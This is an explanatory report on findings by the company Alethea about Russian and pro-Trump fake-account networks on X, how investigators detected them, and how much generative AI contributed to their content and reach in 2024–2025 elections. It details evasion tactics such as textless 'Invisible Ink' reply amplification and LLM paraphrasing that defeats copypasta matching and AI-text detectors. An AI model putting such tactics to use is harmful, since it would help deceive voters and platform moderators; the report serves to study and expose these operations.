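# Alethea's findings on AI-generated content in influence operations and elections

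## How Alethea investigates influence campaigns, and its first report on the 2024 election

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media, its operators usually use accounts that pose as ordinary citizens. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video, gives them a cheap way to invent those citizens and write their opinions. Alethea, an American company that investigates covert campaigns and sells software to detect them, published findings on several networks of such accounts between the 2024 US presidential election and the November 2026 midterms.

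Lisa Kaplan founded Alethea in 2019. A year earlier, Kaplan was digital director for the re-election campaign of Angus King, an independent senator from Maine. Brookings' *How campaigns can protect themselves from deepfakes, disinformation, and social media manipulation* contains Kaplan's account of that work. Campaign staff watched for bursts of activity that real people would not produce, such as 40 out-of-state shares within a second of posting. Before answering a false story, they weighed how likely it was that fake accounts had started or spread it, and how likely it was to reach real voters and lose King votes. Kaplan advised leaving a story alone if nobody was reading it, and warned journalists not to treat likes and shares as a measure of credibility, because bots can inflate both.

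Alethea began by selling its analysts' time and later automated their techniques in a platform called Artemis. *Cybersecurity startup Alethea is helping corporations and individuals detect and mitigate misinformation* (Brewster, 2023) reported that the company had raised $10 million from Ballistic Ventures and was testing the platform with about eight customers. Kaplan's pitch to Brewster was that "disinformation is the new malware" and that it targets every company, whether or not the company has noticed. Alethea therefore earns money when buyers believe that covert campaigns are common, sophisticated and hard to spot without specialist tools. This is a reason to be cautious about how it describes campaigns, but not to doubt its counts of accounts and posts, most of which other investigators could check.

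### Signs of coordination

Investigators can rarely identify an influence network from a single fake account, so they look for similarities that accounts run by unrelated people would be unlikely to share. Alethea's *Writing with Invisible Ink* (2024), its first major report on that year's elections, applies this method to accounts on X, formerly Twitter.

Much of Alethea's evidence came from the accounts' creation dates. Of the 2,087 active accounts it examined, at least 88% came from batches of 25 or more created on the same date, and 65% from batches of 100 or more. Somebody created 545 of them in one 24-hour period in November 2023. Most of the handles combined a Western first name, usually a woman's, with a surname and a string of digits. X suggests handles of that form by default, so the pattern is weak evidence on its own. Some accounts shared a profile photo, including two that appeared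 less than a day apart. Two others posted the same picture of the German politician Friedrich Merz in the same minute, with slightly different captions. Every post came through X's website, none through a phone, at a pace that Alethea thought nobody could keep up without automation.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but together they are hard to explain away. None of them depends on how the content was made. People can write all of a fake network's posts themselves, and a real voter can use a chatbot to draft an honest opinion. A script that pastes the same link into a thousand conversations is automated, but it doesn't generate anything new. To show that an operator used generative AI, an investigator needs other evidence, such as telltale flaws in an image or an AI company's usage records.

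### Four levels of evidence

Claims about how much a campaign mattered can rest on four kinds of evidence, each harder to obtain than the one before it:

1. Volume posted: how many accounts, posts and websites the operators produced.
2. Views and engagement: what the platform's counters show, whoever or whatever moved them.
3. Authentic engagement: views, likes and replies from real people outside the network.
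4. Effect on beliefs or votes: whether anyone thought or voted differently as a result.

The gaps between these levels can be very large. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) found no post with notable authentic engagement in one sample of 10,066 posts from 9,184 X accounts. DomainTools' *The SDA / Structura / Doppelgänger, Influence Operations, Infrastructure, Reach, and Potential* (2026) estimates the audience for a typical wave of one Russian campaign at 1.5 to 2.7 million users, but the analysts worked largely from the subscriber counts of pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many people might have seen the campaign's content, many of whom had already chosen to follow such channels.

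A campaign's effect on votes is the hardest to establish. In an NPR interview that Alethea reposted, Kaplan broke it down into the two decisions that could swing an election, whether to vote and whom to vote for. Counting posts doesn't measure a campaign's effect on either decision.

### Doppelgänger and the Invisible Ink technique

The network in Alethea's report belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation named for its cloned news websites and first exposed by investigators in 2022. One clone, at washingtonpost[.]pm, copied the design of the real newspaper and put a real reporter's name and photograph on invented articles, while its menu links led to the genuine site. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent explained that search engines generally did not index the clones, and that visitors who typed in the bare address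 saw a blank page or an error. Only the full link to a particular article worked. The operators therefore had to bring in readers through advertisements and, above all, fake social media accounts.

In February and March 2024, Alethea found 5,314 such accounts on X, along with 81 websites. It analyzed a first batch of 2,129 accounts in detail, so the report's percentages describe that batch and may not hold for the other 3,185.

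The accounts had two jobs. Seed accounts, which Alethea also calls posters, published the original messages. Amplifier accounts spread them. Only 258 accounts in the first batch published anything original on their own profiles, yet the batch as a whole produced at least 310,734 posts and mentioned 61,119 other accounts. The technique that Alethea named Invisible Ink connects the two groups, and it works like this:

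1. A seed account posts a message, often with an image and a link. Most seed accounts did this only once or twice.
2. An amplifier account copies the web address of that post and pastes it, with no words of its own, as a reply in a conversation between strangers.
3. X displays the pasted address as a quote of the original post and adds one to that post's repost count. The stranger who receives the reply also gets a notification.

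Outside researchers usually collect data through X's API, which lets software request posts in bulk, and search by keyword or account name. A search for the message's wording finds the seed post but misses the thousands of replies that spread it, because those replies contain no text. To find the amplifying accounts, an investigator must already have their usernames or the address of each seed post.

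Alethea concluded that the operators wanted to avoid detection, which is plausible, but dividing the labour also kept the seed posts up for longer, with their inflated repost counts intact. X regularly suspended the amplifiers, which the operators had made little effort to disguise and could replace cheaply. Other investigators soon saw much the same arrangement. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets US audience on X to discredit Georgian protests* (2024) describes a "sister network" of accounts, all created that May, which had no followers and only replied to other people.

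Links in the seed posts led through two intermediate websites before the fake news page. These sites kept the final address out of the post, where X might have blocked it, and probably sorted visitors by country. Visitors from the United States, Germany or France reached the propaganda, while those from Mexico or Hong Kong got only as far as a landing page.

The messages often used the first person, as if a local citizen were speaking. English posts attacked President Biden and argued that money for Ukraine or Israel would be better spent on the southern border. German posts favoured the far-right party AfD. Alethea saw a change of strategy, since earlier Russian operations had stirred up both left and right while this network pushed only right-wing positions. Alethea found no evidence that any candidate or party knew about the help.

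### How much of the network was AI-generated

The report's firmest evidence of AI is in the profile pictures. Faces generated by a GAN, or generative adversarial network, made up 22% of them, or around 460 accounts. A GAN learns to produce portraits of people who do not exist by training one neural network to make images that a second network cannot tell from photographs. The method is years older than ChatGPT. Another 52% of the pictures were cartoons, including anime characters and "Bored Ape" images, and 19% were taken from other sources, such as the green Android robot. Alethea did not explain how it recognised the GAN-generated faces, so outsiders cannot judge how many it may have missed or misidentified.

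Alethea identified no other AI-generated material. Reverse image searches found no match for some of the pictures in the posts, but Alethea inferred only that these were "original to this network"; a person with ordinary editing software could have made them. Alethea also did not claim that a large language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to a prompt, had written any of the messages.

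That silence is weak evidence that nobody used one. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company whose work Alethea cites, had already linked Doppelgänger to AI-written news articles. Stronger evidence came two months after Alethea's report, when OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) described how the company had banned four clusters of accounts that used its models to write comments, translate articles and edit website copy for the operation. Some of the comments appeared on X, from accounts that typically posted once or twice, beside odd-looking links that redirected to Doppelgänger sites. Those accounts look very much like Alethea's seed accounts. OpenAI could see what its customers had asked its models to write, whereas Alethea had only the finished posts, and a short, fluent complaint about border security looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Some of the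 text in Alethea's sample may well have come from a chatbot, but the report doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

### How far the posts travelled

The network was large by volume, and its views and engagement made it look successful at first glance. Its English-language posts regularly drew about 1,300 or 2,600 reposts and more than 5,000 views, even though most of the accounts posting them had no followers.

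Alethea attributed the reposts to the network itself, with high confidence, because the numbers were so uniform. Reposts by real audiences do not repeatedly stop at the same two totals. (The larger total is double the smaller, so one guess is that the amplifiers ran through a fixed list either once or twice.) Alethea could observe the reposting directly in only one case, because X had already suspended the amplifiers behind the other posts Alethea reviewed. In that case, three accounts published identical Ukrainian-language posts at 15:51 GMT on 25 January 2024. The reposts began at 17:02, came in rapidly and then stopped abruptly, and the total had reached 8,881 by the following afternoon.

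The view counts were low for the number of reposts. If a post with 1,300 to 2,600 reposts had little more than 5,000 views, it gained between two and four views each time an account pasted it into a stranger's conversation, and some of those views may have come from the network's own accounts. X had also restricted 2,004 of the 2,087 active accounts, so users had to click through a warning to see them. Alethea reported that the quote posts drew no noteworthy authentic engagement. This fits well with OpenAI's figures, which show that a typical Doppelgänger post on X had around 1,000 shares, no likes and no replies.

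Alethea measured no effect on beliefs or votes, but it wrote in its summary that the narratives "will inevitably benefit conservative candidates". That conclusion does not follow, because hardly any real people appear to have engaged with the posts. Kaplan was more careful in the press release by Alethea (2024), saying that the strategy would reduce support for Ukraine "if effective".

Overstating an influence operation's impact can help the people running it. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm behind the operation. They concluded that observers had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact and that the firm had exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. For example, in an internal document included in the FBI's affidavit, the agency listed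 15 publications about Doppelgänger and took the attention as a sign that Western countries feared the project's effectiveness.

### Who ran it

Alethea judged that the network was "almost certainly" part of Doppelgänger. The evidence for that is good, since Recorded Future had already tied several of the websites in the network's redirect chains to the operation. More strikingly, Alethea claimed that the GRU, Russia's main military intelligence directorate, was "likely" using the network, though elsewhere in the report it made the same claim without "likely".

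The evidence for this second judgement was thinner. Two of the 81 websites belonged to InfoRos, a Russian news agency that the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2021 over its ties to the GRU. A known Doppelgänger address had once redirected to one of them. Two cloned sites also shared a domain registration service with APT28, a GRU hacking group, but that service takes ordinary paying customers. Alethea recognised in another case that links alone are ambiguous. When it found a post that led to a site in the American Natural News family, it attributed this to convenience and did not infer cooperation.

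Alethea also said that Structura, the technology company that works alongside the Social Design Agency, was a subsidiary of the state defence conglomerate Rostec. A week earlier, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024) had named Nikolai Tupikin as Structura's chief executive and current owner. The Treasury stated that Structura and the Social Design Agency had carried out the campaign at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin.

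The September 2024 affidavit supports the Treasury's account with evidence that no outside company could have gathered. It draws on the Social Design Agency's records, including notes by its founder, Ilya Gambashidze, from at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. The FBI agent concluded that Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff, directed the work. One planning document calls for "perishable" accounts to post comments, a term that fits the amplifier accounts Alethea found.

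Alethea knew of earlier leaks that pointed to the president's office, but argued that they did not rule out a role for the GRU. Two years later, that position is still barely tenable. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes newer files that again show presidential officials overseeing the Social Design Agency. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination with the Presidential Administration*, gnidaproject considers it highly likely that one pseudonymous correspondent in those files has GRU connections. But the correspondent's messages mostly concern vandalism in Western cities and a separate disinformation group, and they do not show that the GRU was behind fake accounts on X. The best-documented chain of command for Doppelgänger still runs from the Presidential Administration to the Social Design Agency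 and Structura.

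## Autumn 2024: Alethea calls the use of generative AI limited

On 4 September 2024, two months before the presidential election, the US government published the FBI's affidavit on Doppelgänger. In SC Media's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts*, Kaplan said influence operations had changed a lot since earlier elections, partly because some people now ran them for money or sold them as a service. Kaplan added that operators were also beginning to use generative AI, "though their employment has so far been limited".

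Kaplan didn't say whether the number of operations using AI, the share of their material that AI produced, or its effect on voters was limited. According to the affidavit, Doppelgänger's operators had used generative AI to make social media advertisements about US politicians, and the FBI had identified five of their OpenAI accounts.

### The Stormkiller network

Alethea was by then tracking another Russian network on X. Alethea's *Stormkiller* describes 77 accounts that published 113 original posts, often with several videos or images attached. At least 60 of these accounts also spread each other's posts, quoting them more than 9,000 times in replies to other users. The method resembled Invisible Ink, which Alethea had described in March, except that the same accounts both posted and spread the content. They also added their own text when replying to news organisations, typically asking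 the outlet to check whether a video was genuine or demanding to know why it was hiding the story. One account sent the BBC dozens of such replies.

Alethea linked the network with moderate confidence to Matryoshka, a Russian operation, also called Operation Overload, that is known for pestering journalists in this way. Alethea suspected that the operators had stolen as many as 56 of the accounts from real users. Many had stopped posting in 2013 or 2014 and resumed in 2024, in English instead of Turkish, Portuguese or Spanish.

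After the affidavit came out, the network began spreading videos in which well-known investigators appeared to clear Russia. A video with Microsoft's branding, posted on 10 September, claimed that Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had called Matryoshka "a complex and dangerous project of Ukraine". Higgins publicly condemned the video as fake. Another video, posted on 18 September, used the name of Check First, an organisation that had helped to expose Operation Overload, and claimed that Ukrainians had produced more than 20,000 fakes since July. Alethea named the tactic Stormkiller because Microsoft labels the groups behind such operations "Storm" and the videos seemed intended to kill the Justice Department's allegations.

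A separate set of at least 420 accounts, all with Turkish names, only reposted. Less than half an hour after the Higgins video appeared, they reposted it at least 76 times in under a minute. Alethea presented both the videos and the bots as a change that followed the affidavit. This is convincing for the videos, which respond directly to its allegations, but less clear for the bots. A *Washington Post* article excerpted by Alethea dates the bots' creation to between 2 and 8 September, so the operators had apparently begun building the botnet two days before the affidavit was public.

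The network's other main American target was Kamala Harris, especially after the Democratic convention in August. Its posts falsely claimed that Harris had a low IQ, perhaps because of old head injuries, and was showing early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Others alleged that her family's secret ties to the drug industry gave her a financial reason to promote puberty blockers, or that she was a Marxist because her grandfather had taught Marxism in Zambia and India.

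### Little sign of AI in the network

Alethea identified AI-generated material only in profile pictures, on at least seven of the 77 accounts. One of these accounts had the screen name Jean Carlo Saldaña, the name Shane Barratt in its biography, and an AI-generated portrait of a woman. The seven accounts are at least 9% of the network, compared with 22% in the network Alethea had described in March. The difference is probably weak evidence of the operators' interest in AI, because a stolen account already has a name, a history and often a photograph.

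Alethea called the videos "inauthentic", "faked" and "forged", but never AI-generated. Putting a Microsoft logo on a clip and falsely attributing a quotation takes only ordinary editing software. But AI may have been used in ways that Alethea did not detect or did not look for. Recorded Future (2024) described Operation Undercut, a Russian operation with similar tactics, as relying mainly on AI-enhanced videos and images that impersonated news organisations, and investigators found Matryoshka itself using AI tools in 2025. Alethea published no analysis of how the Stormkiller videos were made, so its report supports the finding that seven portraits were AI-generated but does not show whether AI was used elsewhere.

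### What the engagement figures show

Alethea said the network's posts drew more engagement than it had seen from related operations. The 113 original posts received at least 1,232 reposts and about 15,000 likes, an average of roughly 11 reposts and 133 likes per post.

Much of the reposting was fake. The Higgins and Check First videos alone received at least 349 reposts, or 28% of the total if the total includes both. Alethea attributed the reposts of the Higgins video to the botnet, and those of the Check First video to a group of probably inauthentic accounts that otherwise promoted cryptocurrency. Without these two videos, the average falls to about eight reposts per post.

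The likes are harder to judge because X had stopped showing who liked a post, so Alethea could not tell whether they came from voters, bots or both. The posts had an oddly high number of likes, about 12 for every repost. By contrast, the Check First video, whose audience Alethea thought was largely fake, had fewer likes than reposts. Real people may have liked the other posts, or the operators may have got their likes from a different supplier.

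The vast majority of the 9,000 quote posts drew no response. Of the four levels of evidence introduced earlier, Alethea could therefore document volume and some engagement, but not how much of that engagement was authentic.

### How other operations used AI in 2024

US intelligence agencies took much the same view of AI as Kaplan. ODNI, the office that coordinates them, wrote in *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia and Iran were both using generative AI in their efforts to influence the election. AI was improving and speeding up parts of their work, but the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize such operations".

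AI companies could check this against their customers' requests. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), published that October, covers more than 20 operations and deceptive networks the company had disrupted since the start of the year, some of them run by hackers rather than propagandists. Four had produced content about elections, and only one of those, in Rwanda, dealt solely with elections. The most relevant to American voters was an Iranian operation that generated comments and long articles about the US election, along with material on Gaza, Venezuela and Scottish independence. Most of the social media posts OpenAI traced to it had few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone was sharing the articles there.

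OpenAI placed all four in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and rates how far an operation has spread beyond the platforms and communities where it started. AI could still be useful to an operation with a low rating. One of the four, which OpenAI called A2Z, used OpenAI's models to write biographies for fake people, analyse other users' posts and draft replies in at least 11 languages. OpenAI matched about 150 accounts on X and Facebook to this activity and thought that an operation of that size would once have needed a large team of trolls. But the most popular account it found on X had 222 followers. After OpenAI cut off access, the accounts it had identified stopped posting for weeks.

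The case with the widest reach in OpenAI's report was a hoax about AI. In June, an X account posted what looked like an error message from a Russian troll whose ChatGPT credits had run out. OpenAI concluded that a person, probably in the United States, had written the message by hand. A screenshot of the original post shows three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further.

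OpenAI's evidence is incomplete because the company could see only its own customers. It also had a commercial interest in finding that abuse of its products achieved little, although its low engagement figures match what other investigators found.

The Justice Department described a more ambitious use of AI in July 2024, when it announced the seizure of two domains and the search of 968 X accounts belonging to a Russian bot farm. A deputy editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised the development of software that could create and run fake personas in bulk. Its users belonged to an organisation led by an officer of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The two domains let them run their own email servers and create the addresses they needed to register X accounts.

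The operation used AI mainly to invent the account holders, many of them supposedly American. The messages could be quite traditional. Most of the examples the department published are videos of Vladimir Putin, including one, posted by "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, about territory that Poland had supposedly received as a gift from Stalin. The examples date from October and November 2023, a year before the election. The department established that a Russian security service had used AI to create fake Americans, but it gave no figures for views or engagement, so it did not show that many people in the United States had listened to them.

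### CopyCop, the heaviest user

Kaplan's description fits CopyCop least well. CopyCop was a network of fake news websites, probably operated from Russia. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) identified 12 of the sites, which together had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024. The operators took stories from real outlets, including Fox News, Al Jazeera and the Russian site Gazeta.ru, and had an LLM translate or rewrite them with a political slant. New articles appeared every hour, apparently without anyone checking them. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model to take a conservative stance against the French government's "liberal policies".

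In the three days after that report came out on 9 May, the operators registered nearly all of their 120 new websites, most of them about the US election. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports more than 1,000 invented journalists across the new sites.

DCWeekly, an older site with close ties to the network, offers a rare chance to measure what AI added. Its operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they switched to AI-assisted rewriting. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and they covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were no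 less persuasive than the older ones. The researchers could not rule out that something else at DCWeekly had changed at the same time. The experiment also showed participants the articles directly, so it did not test whether anyone would have come across them otherwise.

In early June 2024, Recorded Future found little or no sharing of CopyCop's AI-written articles on social media, except for those from one new French-themed site. The stories that spread were ones people had written for the purpose. One such hoax claimed that President Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former home of King Charles, and a single post about it drew more than 250,000 views in 24 hours.

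The AI-written articles may still have been useful. Wack and colleagues think DCWeekly's operators wanted them mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper when it published an invented story. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one such story that the site helped spread, about Zelensky buying luxury yachts. Counting how often people shared the AI-written articles would miss this contribution. Some of the human-written hoaxes also came with videos that probably used AI-generated faces and voices.

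The network's use of AI later became harder for AI companies to see. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, it was probably generating articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, a model that operators can run on their own computers.

"Limited" describes most of the operations known in September 2024 reasonably well, but it is wrong for CopyCop, which depended on an LLM for most of what it published. Where investigators had audience figures for AI-written material, the audience was nearly always small.

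### Reach and effect across the 2024 elections

Most of this evidence concerns individual operations. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

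For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using actors, voice impersonators or photo editors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the most successful Russian fakes of the campaign was made without AI, in a video that used a hired actor to falsely accuse Harris of a hit-and-run. Swenson (2024), in *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm*, reported that it had been seen millions of times.

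The database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many may be missing. It is also better suited to fake videos and voices than to networks like the ones Alethea studies, because one fake recording of a president is much more likely to make the news than a thousand chatbot-written replies from imaginary voters. The cost argument also fits single fakes better than networks, since the few hundred dollars that may buy one good fake video won't pay people to rewrite 19,000 articles.

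Browsing records give a better idea of what ordinary people came across. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* combined surveys with the browsing logs of 1,069 American adults, about six million visits in total, and checked the sites against expert lists. AI-generated untrustworthy sites reached more people than in 2020 but made up a small fraction of all visits to untrustworthy sites. *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk on the project by Ross Dahlke. Dahlke put the share of people who visited at least one untrustworthy site, excluding AI-generated ones, at 44% in 2016, 26% in 2020 and 16% in 2024. The 2020 and 2024 logs ran from four weeks before the vote to one week after.

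This is good evidence that AI-generated websites did not reach much of the American public, but much weaker evidence about any particular site. If 50,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States had visited one of CopyCop's sites, a panel of this size would most likely have included none of them. The researchers also counted visits to websites, not posts that people saw while scrolling through X. They would have almost entirely missed the Stormkiller network, whose posts made their claims in videos and images and did not link to fake news sites.

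*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) brought together evidence from many countries. A study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found fewer than two dozen with AI-generated content. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers examined on its platforms during the 2024 elections, and the News Literacy Project found about 6% in the US election misinformation it tracked. These percentages are useful for false claims, but they leave out a lot of what influence operations post. A fact-checker can test whether Harris was in a car accident, but wouldn't check an opinion such as "I'm tired of paying for Ukraine's war", even if the taxpayer who supposedly wrote it did not exist.

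Simon and Altay argue more generally that it has always been harder to reach people with misinformation and change their minds than to produce it. People have limited attention and mostly rely on a few sources they trust. Even professional campaigns struggle to persuade them. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They accept that conversations with LLMs have changed people's opinions in experiments, but those participants were paid to take part, while a fake account with 20 followers has to find its own audience.

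They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the 2024 elections, but not subtler ones. If AI-generated content had swayed voters in large numbers, they argue, it would probably have left traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. This is a good argument against a large effect, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect a campaign that changed one vote in a thousand. A change that small might still matter in a very close state. To detect it, researchers would need to compare a very large number of voters who saw a network's AI-generated posts with similar voters who did not, and only the platforms have records of who saw the posts.

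## 2025: PromptPasta, a network that posted AI-written replies

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 fake accounts on X whose operators apparently used an LLM to write their posts. The accounts began posting shortly before the 2024 presidential election. In the last 90 days covered by the report, published in August 2025, they together averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. They occasionally reposted pro-Trump influencers but otherwise only replied to people outside the network, often within 5 to 15 minutes and sometimes within about a minute. The replies contained no links, and Alethea saw no images in them.

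The earliest replies tried to influence whether people voted and for whom. Some urged Republicans to turn out for Trump. Others, with hashtags such as #NoVote, complained about both candidates and said the Democrats had become too keen on war in Gaza and Ukraine. Many of the accounts introduced themselves with phrases like "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". After Trump took office, the accounts mostly praised members of the new administration, especially the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In the second half of January 2025, about a fifth of their posts mentioned Rachel Maddow, a liberal television presenter who had just announced that she would return to the air five nights a week.

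### Why varied wording is hard to match

Copypasta, the same text posted word for word by many accounts, is easy to catch. Software can turn each post into a short code and look for codes that recur, but changing a single word changes the code. PromptPasta is Alethea's name for many differently worded versions of one message, written by an LLM. Suppose an operator wanted to create the impression that a town loved its library:

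- "The library's new evening hours are a great help to working parents."
- "As a working parent, I'm so grateful the library stays open later now."
- "Longer opening times at the library make life easier for mums and dads with jobs."

Neither exact matching nor a search for shared three-word phrases finds any overlap between the three posts, although a reader can see that they make the same point.

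Software can also compare meanings. For *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to paraphrase copypasta from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. They called the result AIPasta. The ratio of different words to total words was 44% higher in AIPasta than in the copypasta.

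Its meaning changed much less. To measure that, the researchers turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. They scored the similarity of two posts as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. Paraphrasing lowered the similarity by only about 7%. The researchers had found the original copypasta by linking posts that scored at least 0.9, so a somewhat lower threshold might have caught many of the paraphrases too. But it would also catch real people who agree with each other, such as parents who like longer library hours.

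AI-text detectors performed poorly. Dash and colleagues tested five on the election posts, and the best classified 64% correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Another identified 99% of the copypasta as human-written but only 5% of the paraphrases as AI-written. Two of the five detectors date from 2019, so these results are a poor guide to how newer ones would perform, but a reply of one or two sentences contains very little text for any detector to analyse.

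### What exposed the network

Alethea had to rely mainly on the kinds of signs it had used in 2024. Most of the accounts came in batches, each created on a single day, and Alethea found no major news event that would explain so many real people joining X on those days. Their profile pictures came mostly from other people's accounts, stock photography sites and obscure memes. A few accounts shared a picture, and some paired a typically male name with a photo of a woman.

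Alethea also lists "identical replies" among the signs of coordination. If some replies really were identical, ordinary copypasta detection would have found part of the network, but Alethea does not say how many were.

The accounts posted between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time and almost never at weekends. American politics continues at weekends and a script can run every day, so a person who worked weekdays was probably switching the system on and off. The daily hours are weaker evidence of this, because accounts that reply within minutes will keep roughly the same hours as the journalists and influencers they reply to.

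Some posts contained uncorrected mistakes, such as the hashtag #Trump2021 or "Caroline" for Karoline. In one post, the hashtag #MAGA ran straight into the web address of a picture, and Alethea inferred that the operators had meant to attach an image. The text may instead have come from an older post, either because the operators reused somebody else's or because a model imitated one. Software that collects posts from X often copies the picture's address with the text.

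### The evidence for an LLM

None of this shows who or what wrote the replies. As evidence of AI, Alethea pointed first to their language. Replies about Leavitt kept calling her "honest" and "transparent" in slightly different sentences, as one would expect if the operators had sent a model the same instruction many times. But people working from talking points would produce much the same thing, and so would the synonym-swapping programs that spammers used long before ChatGPT. The volume doesn't show that AI wrote the replies either, since a handful of staff could write 390 short replies in a day.

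The best evidence is one post that used the wording of a chatbot's stock refusal, including the phrase "simply here to assist you with your request". Alethea's analysts tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, among others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned exactly the same message when they gave it a prompt that might break its rules, but at other times it answered that prompt normally. Alethea called this "not conclusive" and said only that the operators may have used Gemini for some of the content.

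That is about right. The refusal came from an account that already belonged to a suspicious network, and it matched a real model's output word for word, so a script probably posted a model's answer to X without anyone reading it. Leaked refusals can also be jokes, like the hand-written ChatGPT error of June 2024, but that is less likely here. The evidence that the model was Gemini is weaker than the evidence that it was an LLM, because chatbots share a lot of boilerplate and Alethea could not try every model with every prompt.

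The analysts also asked Gemini about the message, and it answered that the wording sounded like a Google model's. This adds almost no evidence, because a chatbot has no record of what it has written for other customers. It can only judge whether the phrase sounds like Google's style, and it may well be wrong.

The error and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025, so neither can show how the operators wrote their replies before the election. They plausibly used an LLM then too, because similar networks were already doing so. Almost a year before Alethea named PromptPasta, *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a very similar network of at least 686 X accounts that posed as conservatives and used LLMs to reply to real users. On election day, DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) reported that Elise Thomas, a researcher, had found at least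 several dozen pro-Trump accounts using generative AI and had confirmed her suspicions by looking for leaked refusals.

### The split over the Epstein files

In May and June 2025, about 140 of the accounts called for the release of the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, and praised Trump, Attorney General Pam Bondi and FBI director Kash Patel for promising it. The accounts went quiet from late June until early July. On 7 July the Justice Department announced that it would not release an Epstein "client list". When the accounts resumed, some defended the decision while others attacked Bondi and Trump. One account that had praised Bondi in May now alleged a cover-up.

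Alethea took the split as a sign that an LLM was following online opinion instead of a script. But a model doesn't follow the news unless somebody supplies it, and Alethea did not know what the operators were supplying. They must at least have given the model some information about the post it was replying to. A model asked for a friendly reply to an angry post about Bondi may agree with the post, even if the operators would have preferred otherwise.

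Alethea itself moved towards this explanation a month later, when *AI-Driven Bot Network Targets Pharmaceutical Brands* (2025) found that some bots had undercut Trump's position on drug prices by echoing the media posts they were answering. The replies about Maddow also fit this explanation. Between January and May, the network both praised and criticised her, sometimes from the same account, and it's hard to see why anyone running a pro-Trump network would order the praise.

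Alethea's *How the Epstein Files Blew Up a Pro-Trump AI Bot Network* offers a different account, in which the bots drew on different partisan sources and ended up arguing with one another. Such arguments are hard to reconcile with the August report, which found that the accounts replied only to posts from outside the network.

The operators may also have caused the split. They could have rewritten some accounts' instructions during the pause, perhaps because real Trump supporters were angry and a network that never complained would have looked odd. Or they may have been working for more than one client. Comparing each reply with the post above it would help distinguish these explanations. If the critical replies appeared mainly under critical posts, the model was probably echoing those posts. If particular accounts kept to one side regardless of the post, they probably had different instructions.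 Alethea published no such comparison, so its reading is possible but not the most likely one.

### Does paraphrasing make a message more persuasive?

People who see the same sentence repeated may realise that somebody is pushing it. Paraphrasing might therefore not only hide a network but also make its posts pass for the opinions of different people. Dash and colleagues tested this on 1,200 American adults in mid-2024. One group saw feeds in which seven of the ten posts repeated the same message word for word (copypasta), another saw feeds in which seven were AI paraphrases (AIPasta), and a control group saw neither. Each participant read one feed about the supposedly stolen 2020 election and one about a supposed plot behind the pandemic, and answered questions after each.

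Neither kind of repetition had a statistically significant effect on belief across the whole sample. AIPasta raised participants' estimates of how many other people accepted the campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Copypasta raised them by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The half-point difference between the two could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that paraphrasing works better than copying.

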